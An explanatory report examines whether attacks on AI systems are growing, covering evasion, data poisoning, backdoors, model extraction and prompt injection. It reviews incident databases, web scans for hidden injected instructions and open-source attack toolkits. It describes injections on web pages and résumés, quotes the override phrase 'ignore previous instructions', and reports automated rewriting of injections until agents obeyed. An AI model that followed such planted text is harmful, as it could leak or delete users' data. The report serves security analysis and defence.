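# Why adversarial attacks on AI systems are growing: public attack tools, opaque models and wider exposure

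## What an attack on an AI system is, and what could make attacks more common

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, to extract information it should keep private, or to copy it. The target may be a spam filter, a face check on a benefits website, a malware scanner or a chatbot. Such a system is built around a model, a mathematical function whose settings (its parameters) come from training on large amounts of data. An attacker can target the training data, the inputs the model receives or the answers it returns. An attacker can also exploit bugs in the ordinary software around the model.

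Explanations for the growth in attacks on AI systems usually cite three causes: attack methods and code are public; models are hard to explain, even for their owners; and data pipelines, cloud links and APIs (the interfaces through which other programs send requests to a model) expose more of each system to outsiders. Testing these explanations requires defining what counts as an attack and working out how each cause would make attacks more common.

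### Four kinds of attack

Evasion is an attack on a trained model through its inputs. An input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. For instance, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter that has learned to flag "free money". In a more serious case, people tried to fool ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, in order to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. They wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of someone else. ID.me found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

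Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from or looks up. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail addresses to try to retrain Google's spam filter to let later malicious mail through. In the same year Twitter users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down. Both attacks relied on a model that kept learning after its release. A backdoor is a subtler result of poisoning, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with that patch to the class the researchers had chosen.

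Model extraction is copying a model, or part of it, by studying its answers. For example, a firm could open an account with a rival's house-valuation service, submit fifty thousand invented houses and train its own model on the returned prices to imitate the rival's. Vassilev and colleagues say an exact copy is out of reach, but an imitation that performs about as well may be enough for the attacker, because extraction is often a step towards another goal. Researchers who wanted to get mail past Proofpoint's email protection first trained a surrogate model to imitate it, then used what they learned from the surrogate against the real system.

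Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it in as a user, which is the direct form, or place it in content the model reads, which is the indirect form. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white letters on a white page telling the screening software to rate the candidate highly. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. The victim of an indirect attack is often the model's own user, and the harm can be greater when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as email or payments.

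Some writers treat jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, as a type of prompt injection. Others treat the two as separate because a prompt injection doesn't have to break any rules. Two counts of "prompt injections" may therefore include different kinds of attack.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A larger confusion is over the phrase "AI attack", which can mean an attack on an AI model or an attack that uses one. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "Adversarial AI" and the second "Offensive AI", and notes that academic works and newspaper articles tend to conflate them. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI to attack people, without harming any AI system. The applicant with the white text is attacking an AI system, using only a word processor.

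Some cases belong to both categories. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain malicious code attacks the chatbot first and a third party afterwards. MalGAN, a generative model built by researchers, produces malware meant to evade AI-based detectors, so AI is both the tool and the target. Most of these cases can be classified by target. If the attacker is trying to fool, drain or copy an AI system, it is an attack on AI, whatever tools the attacker uses. The deepfakes at ID.me count as attacks on AI for that reason. The distinction matters for any claim about growth because a jump in "AI attacks" reported in a survey may consist largely of phishing emails, which the opacity of a company's own models does not explain.

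Some attacks are carried out by defenders and researchers rather than criminals. Schröer and colleagues note that defenders use the same techniques to test their own systems. Researchers also carried out several of the best-known evasions of commercial products as demonstrations, including the Proofpoint evasion and one against a malware detector made by the security company Cylance. A catalogue that counts both demonstrations and crimes will therefore grow as the research field grows.

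### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on AI security use "black box" in two unrelated senses, sometimes in the same article. One describes the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can see the model's parameters. Grey-box access covers the range of cases in between, such as when an attacker knows a model's general design but not its parameters.

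The other meaning concerns whether anyone can explain the model, and "opacity" is a better word for it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical training in the onlooker, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms themselves. Secrecy is close to a restriction on access, because the owner could lift it. The claim that models are hard to explain refers to the third kind, which affects the owner as much as everyone else.

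Limited access and opacity are separate properties, and a model can easily have one without the other. Anyone can download a language model with public parameters and inspect every number in it, yet still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. A bank might keep a short decision tree secret, so that outsiders have only black-box access to a model its staff can easily explain. Limited access mostly hinders attackers, while opacity mostly hinders defenders, who have to work out what went wrong and whether a repair has fixed it.

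### Why a small change can fool a model

A change too small for a person to notice can alter a model's answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model and the clearest case. The classifier multiplies each input, such as a pixel in an image, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It chooses one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below.

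Now let an attacker change every input by at most a small amount ε. To push the score up, the attacker raises each input whose weight is positive by ε and lowers each input whose weight is negative by ε. Every one of these changes moves the score in the same direction, and together they move it by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

which is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Take ε = 0.02 and an average weight size of 0.01. With 100 inputs the score can move by 0.02, which will rarely matter. With 10,000 inputs, a modest 100-by-100 image, it can move by 2. No single pixel has changed more than before, but an image that the model had placed in one class with a score of 1 now lands in the other.

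Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If all 10,000 weights have size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift from the aimed change. This is why a model can handle blurry or grainy pictures well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

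Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aimed change on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, a change that leaves the digits easy for a person to read. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a small change is enough to alter the model's answer only if the original score is close to zero compared with the overall size of the weights.

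The same method works on deep neural networks if the weights are replaced with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Their explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in a single region where the network acts as a linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many such regions between the two, and found that the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The sum above shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but researchers still disagree about why deep networks in particular are so easy to fool.

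The recipe also assumes that the attacker knows the weights or the gradient, which requires white-box access. Without it, an attacker has to estimate them from the model's answers, or build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers (also works on the target).

### When an attack pays

That an attack is possible does not mean that anyone will bother. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* starts from the observation that attackers after money have to make a profit on average, counting the failures. In its simplest form the condition is

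p · V > C

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth and C is what an attempt costs. Suppose p is 1% and V is $1,000. The average attempt brings in $10. If it costs $20, the attacker loses money; if it costs $5, the attacker makes money, and has every reason to repeat it. The attack need not have become any cleverer in between. A change in cost on one side of the $10 line alters the size of the loss or profit, while a change that crosses the line turns an attack nobody runs into one that people run all day.

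All three quantities are easy to misjudge. C includes the work of finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and Herley argues that this cost is the main limit on attackers. V is the money the attacker ends up with. A stolen bank password is worth much less than the account balance because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Florêncio and Herley's earlier paper *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This would open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

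Scale also matters, because attackers pay part of the cost only once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the value of an attack as profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack. The paper is about attacks made with AI, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on AI. If development costs $15,000 and each attempt costs another $5, the average cost over 1,000 attempts is $20 per attempt, the losing case above. Over 10,000 attempts, the average falls to $6.50 and the attack is profitable.

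The condition does not fit every attacker. Carlini and colleagues list curiosity, ideology, disruption, espionage and national security as motives other than money for attacking computer systems, and the people who trained Tay to post offensive messages did not expect to be paid. For such attackers, V is whatever the result is worth to them, which outsiders cannot measure, though time and effort still limit what they do.

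Each proposed cause acts on a different part of the inequality. Public methods and tools lower C, because an attacker who can download the attack skips the $15,000 and pays only the $5. But this matters only if attackers want the published methods, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation, so C was already low for such attacks. For systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade one.

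Opacity would raise p. An owner who cannot say why a model gave a wrong answer will find it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary error, or to predict which other inputs will fail in the same way, so weaknesses go unfixed for longer. But a model can be vulnerable without being opaque. Anyone can read the linear classifier's weights and see exactly how it reaches a decision, yet it still got 99% of the altered digits wrong. So if opacity makes attacks more common, it must do so mainly by making models harder to defend.

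Wider exposure gives attackers more targets, which spreads the development cost over more attempts. It also raises V whenever a model gains access to something worth stealing. For example, a chatbot with access to a company's mailbox offers a thief much more than one that can only talk. Exposure can lower C as well, since a model behind a public API is easy to probe. A rise in attacks on connected systems would therefore fit the exposure explanation, but it wouldn't show whether attackers were drawn by the greater value or the easier access.

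## What the records show about growth

Nobody keeps a complete count of attacks on AI systems. People who say attacks are growing rely on databases of harm, lists of software flaws, scans of the web and figures from companies. Most of these count something other than attacks, and few measure the same thing over several years.

### Databases of harm

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, according to Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, gives totals of 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The count grew by about 55% in both 2024 and 2025, after staying below 100 a year until 2022.

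A case can enter the database without anyone having attacked an AI system. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Adolf Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that he was in a relationship with them. Others set up convincing copies of the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt retailer, to collect shoppers' card details. Grok's case was mainly a product failure, though some users may have been trying to provoke it. In the other two, fraudsters used AI to attack people. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the same series, highlights two more cases in which nobody attacked an AI system: a deepfake of the Ukrainian president surrendering and the use of AI in US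 prisons to monitor inmates' calls.

Real attacks are hard to separate from the other entries in the database. It has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that editors fill them in inconsistently, so anyone who wanted a yearly count of attacks would have to read the entries one by one. Counting reports instead of incidents also gives a total about four times as large, since by March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents.

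Human editors decide which incidents go into the AI Incident Database, and Stanford HAI warns that its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the growth rate depends partly on when someone looks it up. The OECD runs a separate monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the database had for all of 2025.

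Both series rise steeply, so the growth in reported harm is unlikely to come from one editorial team's habits. But both depend on the news, and would rise if journalists took more interest in AI failures. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists unclear boundaries between incidents as another known weakness of such databases. For example, a romance scam with two hundred victims could reasonably count as one incident or as two hundred.

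Catalogues devoted to AI security are more relevant but contain far fewer entries. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. The count more likely fell because few people file reports than because attacks declined. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judges the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, which isn't an attack. Krawczyk and colleagues also cite totals from two studies that drew on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. One counted 500 attacks and the other 89 real-world scenarios, but neither total shows whether attacks are increasing.

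### Lists of software flaws

A much larger collection comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of its project on language models, labelled 6,639 "incidents" to see whether they supported the experts' ranking. Of these, 6,297 came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a collection of AI harms and controversies.

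A vulnerability record describes a flaw that someone found, often a researcher or one of the software's maintainers. Criminals may have used that flaw thousands of times, or nobody may ever have used it. About 95% of this collection therefore measures weaknesses in software rather than attacks, and a rise in these records could mean only that more people were looking for flaws.

Lambros and Wilson gathered the vulnerability records by searching for AI-related keywords, which brought in a lot of unrelated material. Of the labelled records, 2,394 fitted none of their 20 risk categories. At least 2,052 of these must have come from the vulnerability databases, because the harm collection supplied only 342 records in total. Most of them therefore cannot be real AI harms, such as discriminatory hiring tools, although Lambros and Wilson describe them that way.

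Three language models sorted the records, and Lambros and Wilson then corrected the counts for the models' mistakes. In outline, the correction is

true number ≈ number labelled × precision ÷ recall

where precision is the share of labels that are right and recall is the share of true cases that the models found. With 100 records labelled as prompt injection, a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%, the estimate would be 186. The 93% is the measured precision for prompt injection, while the recall is only an illustration. Where precision or recall is poorly known, the estimate can move a long way, and the category's place in the ranking becomes uncertain.

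Prompt injection came 1st among the roughly 29 practitioners who voted and 12th by incidents. To compare the whole rankings, Lambros and Wilson used Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, κ would be 0.2 if the rankings agreed 60% of the time and chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The version used to compare the rankings also gives partial credit for near misses. It came to 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance. Prompt injection stayed at the top of the published list, which gives the vote three times the weight of the incidents.

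OWASP's report attributes the low public count of prompt injection exploits to defenders' efforts: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). On this view, the public count understates the danger.

The gap is less certain than that explanation assumes. The 90% interval for prompt injection's place in the incident ranking runs from 4th to 18th, so it may belong near the top. If the low rank is accurate, OWASP's account implies that attackers are making serious attempts and that defences are stopping them. The evidence from real web pages doesn't fit that account well.

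Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, studied pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which sells such an agent. They began with 1.15 million pages that a classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models vote on each page. By that vote, 58,036 pages (5.3%) contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. When the researchers replayed such instructions unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks.

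The researchers then built a program that runs an agent on the page, works out why the injection failed, rewrites it and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The rewritten injections succeeded 79% of the time on average across the agents tested, and up to 95%. The agents were therefore far from secure and had mostly faced attackers who did not keep trying.

OWASP may still be partly right, since developers train models to resist well-known injection phrases, which would stop crude attempts first. But companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, and that risk ranks near the top in both the expert ranking and the incident records. A simpler reason for the gap is that vulnerability databases are poorly suited to recording prompt injection. Their entries usually name a product and version that a patch can fix. Prompt injection exploits how language models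 generally work, so a successful attack often leaves no specific flaw to record.

Changes in OWASP's ranking don't measure growth either. Infosecurity Magazine groups several risks that rose in the 2026 list under a heading about the fastest-growing threats. One of them, "unbounded consumption", rose from 10th to 6th. It involves an attacker running up a system's costs or sending enough queries to copy the model. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many such incidents their search had missed, so the risk's position came from the vote alone. Its rise reflects practitioners' growing concern and doesn't show that attacks became more frequent.

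### Scans of the web

Indirect prompt injections on public web pages are unusual among attacks on AI because outsiders can search for them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google looked for known phrases such as "if you are an AI", used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

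The 32% rise is direct evidence of growth, though over a short period. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that Google did not say how common injections were. The rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive also omits most social media, and a search for known phrases misses anything worded in a new way.

Most of the injections Google found were crude. Some website owners hid jokes telling AI assistants to change their tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Among the malicious injections, a few were meant to steal data and others told the assistant to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts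 that researchers had published in 2025.

Google, which sells AI products and advertises their security, nevertheless forecasts that attacks will increase in both number and quality. Its reasons match the condition p · V > C. More capable AI systems are worth more to an attacker, which raises V, and automating attacks with agents lowers C, the cost of each attempt.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how common injections are. They searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, roughly 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 suspicious phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that scan internet-connected machines found another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387.

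Far fewer people than injections are involved. The 12,075 injections in Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts (roughly, websites), and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the full collection. A request to tell a story on some topic appeared 1,463 times on just two hosts. One site owner can add hundreds of injections by changing a setting that applies to every page, so the number of hosts is often a better guide to how many people are trying this.

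Many of the injections were also defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt the visiting AI, mostly by making it produce random numbers or other nonsense. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. All of these are deliberate attempts to interfere with an AI system, but a publisher trying to keep scrapers away poses a very different problem from a thief.

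Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page, supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate for any group was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, which lacks the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading, because some models could not answer at all when the page was long. That hardly ever happened with plain text, and even the small models ignored more than nine in ten of the injections in that format. Poor attacks seem to fail without much help from a security team, which is another reason to doubt OWASP's explanation.

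In the same study, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had the injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures don't show that the number of pages with injections grew by half in a year, because the sample contains only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. It leaves out any page whose owner had removed one before then, so the earlier totals are unknown and may have been just as high.

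These figures show that injections stay online for a long time. A web scan counts every injection present that day, old or new, so a rise between two scans may mean that people are adding injections faster, or only that few people remove the old ones.

### What companies report

Security companies monitor their customers' systems, so they can observe attacks that never become public. According to Williams and Scurrell, one of these companies, CrowdStrike, reported that attackers had put malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. These attacks targeted AI in working products, so they are better evidence of a real problem than a list of flaws. But one year's figure cannot show growth, and CrowdStrike's customers are not a random sample of organisations.

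CrowdStrike also reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". Williams and Scurrell present this figure alongside the AI Incident Database totals as a sign of accelerating harm. The figure covers attackers who use AI against any target, so it is not evidence about attacks on AI systems.

Surveys of AI incidents can also mix attacks with other failures. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and again in 2025. The share of organisations reporting any incident was 8% in both years, but among those organisations, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey counted any harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so a chatbot that gave a customer bad advice could count. The results suggest that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, but they don't show that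 attackers were responsible.

Researchers put decoy servers online to log every attempt to attack them. These logs come closer to counting attacks, but they are also biased, because automated programs that probe every machine on the internet can fill them without anyone having chosen to target an AI system.

### How a count can rise without more attacks

The number of attacks in any record is the product of three quantities:

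recorded attacks = systems × attacks per system × share recorded

If 1,000 systems suffer one attack each and defenders notice 20% of the attacks, the record shows 200. If better monitoring raises that share to 30%, the record shows 300, a 50% increase even though the number of attacks has not changed. Williams and Scurrell argue that published totals are severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. They may well be right about the totals, but underreporting affects the trend only if the share of attacks that companies report changes, as it might when a new reporting law takes effect.

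Detectors also raise false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when attacks are rare. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% of clean pages and GPT-5.5 about 20%. If a detector scans 100,000 pages, of which 100 contain an injection, and catches all 100 but also flags 4% of the clean pages, it raises 4,096 alarms. If the number of injections doubles, the alarms rise by only 2%. If the injections stay the same but a new version of the detector flags 5% of clean pages, the alarms rise by 24%. When a company publishes the number of "attacks detected" without checking them by hand, changes in that number may mostly reflect changes to its own software.

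The number of attacks counted depends just as much on how an attack is defined. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés supplied by hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. The researchers looked for text that software could read but a person could not, and found it in about 1% of the résumés, or roughly 2,000. In more than 90% of these cases, the hidden text was only data, such as a list of skills the applicant wanted the software to notice. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but a definition limited to hidden instructions would leave perhaps 200 cases.

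The number of systems is the easiest of the three quantities to forget. If attacks rise by 32% while the number of systems rises by 50%, then

1.32 ÷ 1.50 = 0.88

and attacks per system have fallen by 12%. The 50% is invented, since nobody knows how many AI systems were reading the web when Google ran its scans, but AI use has certainly spread. The share of organisations using AI had climbed to 88% by the 2026 edition of the AI Index, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

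The share of résumés containing hidden text peaked in 2024 and dipped slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because applicants sent in more résumés overall. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which is consistent with a small dip at the end.

A police force or an insurer needs the total number of attacks, while the owner of a single chatbot cares about attacks per system. Comparing the two figures also helps test the proposed causes of growth. If attacks only keep pace with the number of systems, the spread of AI is enough to explain the rise. Attacks per system would have to rise for free attack tools to be a cause, and more attempts would have to succeed for opacity to be one.

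### Which kinds of growth the evidence supports

An edited database and an automated news monitor both show growth in reported harm involving AI, so that growth is well supported. Attacks on AI account for an unknown share of the harm.

Prompt injection has almost certainly become far more common since the early 2020s. Zhang and colleagues cite the manipulation of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 as one of the first notable cases in a deployed product. By October 2025, thousands of public web pages contained injections, and over the following year Chen and colleagues confirmed tens of thousands of such pages in a single agent's traffic. The two searches used different methods, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate, but both found far more cases than the handful of anecdotes from 2023. Evidence that the growth continued into 2026 is weaker and rests mainly on Google's 32% figure.

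There is no good evidence that attacks per system are rising, and the résumé data point slightly the other way. Injections found in the wild don't seem to have become much more skilful either. Google still found mostly pranks and experiments in early 2026, and the injections Chen and colleagues collected up to September rarely worked as written. That could change quickly, because the same injections worked well once a program had revised them.

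Records of evasion, data poisoning and model extraction are too sparse to show whether these attacks are rising or falling. ID.me's figure for attempts to fool its face recognition is one of the few large counts of attacks on a working system, and it covers only six months. Someone who copies a model through its API looks much like a paying customer, and poisoned training data can go unnoticed as long as nobody triggers its effect. The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

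## Published attack methods and open-source tools

Anyone can download free software that attacks machine learning models. Researchers wrote most of it to help find and fix weaknesses in models. If these tools are behind the growth in attacks, it must be mainly because they make attacks easier to attempt.

### From papers to software

Researchers published attacks on learning systems long before deep learning became common. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail until the filter lets the message through. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the study of adversarial examples against neural networks to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast method that shifts each pixel in the direction that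 most increases the model's error.

At that stage an attacker had to turn equations into working code. That changed with CleverHans, a library of ready-made attacks whose code dates from 2016, and with Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), both from 2017. By July 2017, *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* already had an appendix listing open-source software for the field.

For *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found 28 such toolkits. Universities produced 22 of them. The number of new releases peaked in 2019. The table gives the paper's figures for six of the tools. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user can add to a project.

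| Tool | First code | Attacks | Defences | New stars, 2021 | New stars, 2025 | Status, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | 18 | 1 | 540 | 221 | inactive |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 55 | 0 | 367 | 151 | inactive |
| ART | 2017 | 74 | 37 | 769 | 837 | active |
| Counterfit | 2021 | 82 | 0 | 454 | 83 | inactive |
| PromptBench | 2023 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 319 | archived |
| LLMart | 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 42 | active |

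About 89% of the attack methods in the 28 tools are for evasion. Few of the tools cover data poisoning, backdoors or model extraction, and only three were made for large language models.

The list omits garak, which the chipmaker NVIDIA maintains, and PyRIT, which Microsoft released in 2024. Both are among the best-known test kits for language models. Owotogbe and colleagues took their search terms from the documentation of 11 older tools, which probably explains the gap. Their results therefore cover the older tools for fooling classifiers better than the newer ones for testing chatbots.

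### What a toolkit automates

Suppose a bank wants to know whether small changes to a loan application could reverse its model's decision. Without a toolkit, an engineer would have to read the research, write code for each attack method, adapt it to the bank's model and decide what counts as a success. A toolkit lets the same attack code work on models built with different software. It also offers a choice of methods, runs the selected one on a batch of inputs, and reports how often the model's answer changed and how large the alterations had to be. Some toolkits can also apply defences, but 15 of the 28 contain only attacks.

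Using ART saves a lot of work. For *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, two researchers used it to attack about 2,200 versions of a model that detects intrusions into computer networks. They varied the model's depth, number of inputs and internal functions, and found that a shallow model with about 30 inputs resisted the attacks better than deeper models trained to withstand them.

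A toolkit doesn't replace the expertise usually needed to build an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In the same experiment, the researchers attribute part of the best model's resistance to gradient masking, which means that the gradient is zero in many places and gives the attack nothing to follow. All three attack methods they used follow gradients, so a different attack might have done much better against that model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had shown that masking can make a model look much safer than it is. Its attacks got around seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year.

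An attacker also has to turn the toolkit's output into an input that can exist in practice. An intrusion detector might receive the number of packets in a connection, their total size and their average size. If 10 packets total 5,000 bytes, the average is 500. A toolkit might find that changing the average to 520 would fool the model, but no real connection can have that average with the same packet count and total. An altered image has no such constraint, which is one reason why attacks that work well on images are harder to use on other kinds of data.

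Toolkits for language models do similar work with text. garak sends a model many known hostile prompts and uses automatic detectors to check the replies. PyRIT can also use a second language model to write the next message in a long conversation and grade the result. Scoring these attacks is harder than scoring attacks on a classifier, where the program only has to check whether the label changed. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 1,000 harmless replies will produce 50 false successes.

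Language-model attack kits replace less expertise than the older kits did, because anyone can type "ignore previous instructions", while computing a gradient takes some mathematics. The newer kits mainly let people try many prompts quickly, which helps a company that has to check thousands of them before each release. An attacker who needs only one working prompt may have less use for them.

### Most toolkits go quiet within a few years

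Owotogbe and colleagues counted a toolkit as active if someone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. By that rule, 5 of the 28 were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had archived it, so people can still read and copy the code but not change it.

To estimate how long a toolkit stays active, they couldn't simply average the lifetimes, because nobody knows how long the five active ones will last. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which is common in medical trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends:

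S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the estimated share of tools still active at age t. Each bracket represents an age at which at least one tool became inactive, where n is the number of tools under observation just beforehand and d is the number that became inactive at that age. The analysis covered 27 tools and excluded the archived one. When the first tool becomes inactive, S falls to 26/27, or 96%. A tool that is still active counts towards n up to its present age and is then removed from n without being added to d.

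The median toolkit stayed active for 40.6 months, a little under three and a half years. About 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five. A tool that stopped changing was counted as active until 180 days after its last change, so development typically stopped after about 35 months.

Attack tools may still work after their developers stop updating them. CleverHans, which was last changed in 2023, has over 6,400 stars, more than any other tool in the study. The lack of updates may even hurt defenders more than attackers, because a company testing its model needs a tool that runs with current software and includes recent methods, while an attacker needs only one method that works on one target.

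None of these figures shows whether criminals use the tools. A star from a student looks the same as one from a security team or a fraudster, and people can download the code without leaving a star. Commits, the saved changes to a project's code, measure only its developers' activity. Owotogbe and colleagues themselves decline to treat stars as evidence of practical use.

The trend in stars still gives little support to the idea that these toolkits drove the recent growth in attacks. The 28 tools together gained about 5,400 stars in 2021 and 2,800 in 2025, so public interest in them roughly halved while prompt injection spread, though some of it may have moved to kits such as garak and PyRIT.

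### Do attackers use the tools?

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has an entry (AML.T0016.000) on adversaries obtaining and using public attack code. The entry shows that security specialists consider this a realistic step in an attack, but it doesn't record how often it happens.

ATLAS also collects case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examined eight cases, mostly from ATLAS, to see whether each attack took place outside a laboratory, against an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. Many did not meet all three conditions. Outsiders had found the Cylance weakness and reported it to the company. In another case, researchers had copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. Such services support more than 100 languages, so copying the whole product would have meant repeating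 the work over 5,000 times, and building a rival from scratch would have been easier.

Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have an easier option. To get malware past a scanner, they can use widely available "packing" software, which scrambles a program's contents and requires no knowledge of machine learning. To change a patient's diagnosis, they could alter the medical record, which takes less effort than subtly altering a scan.

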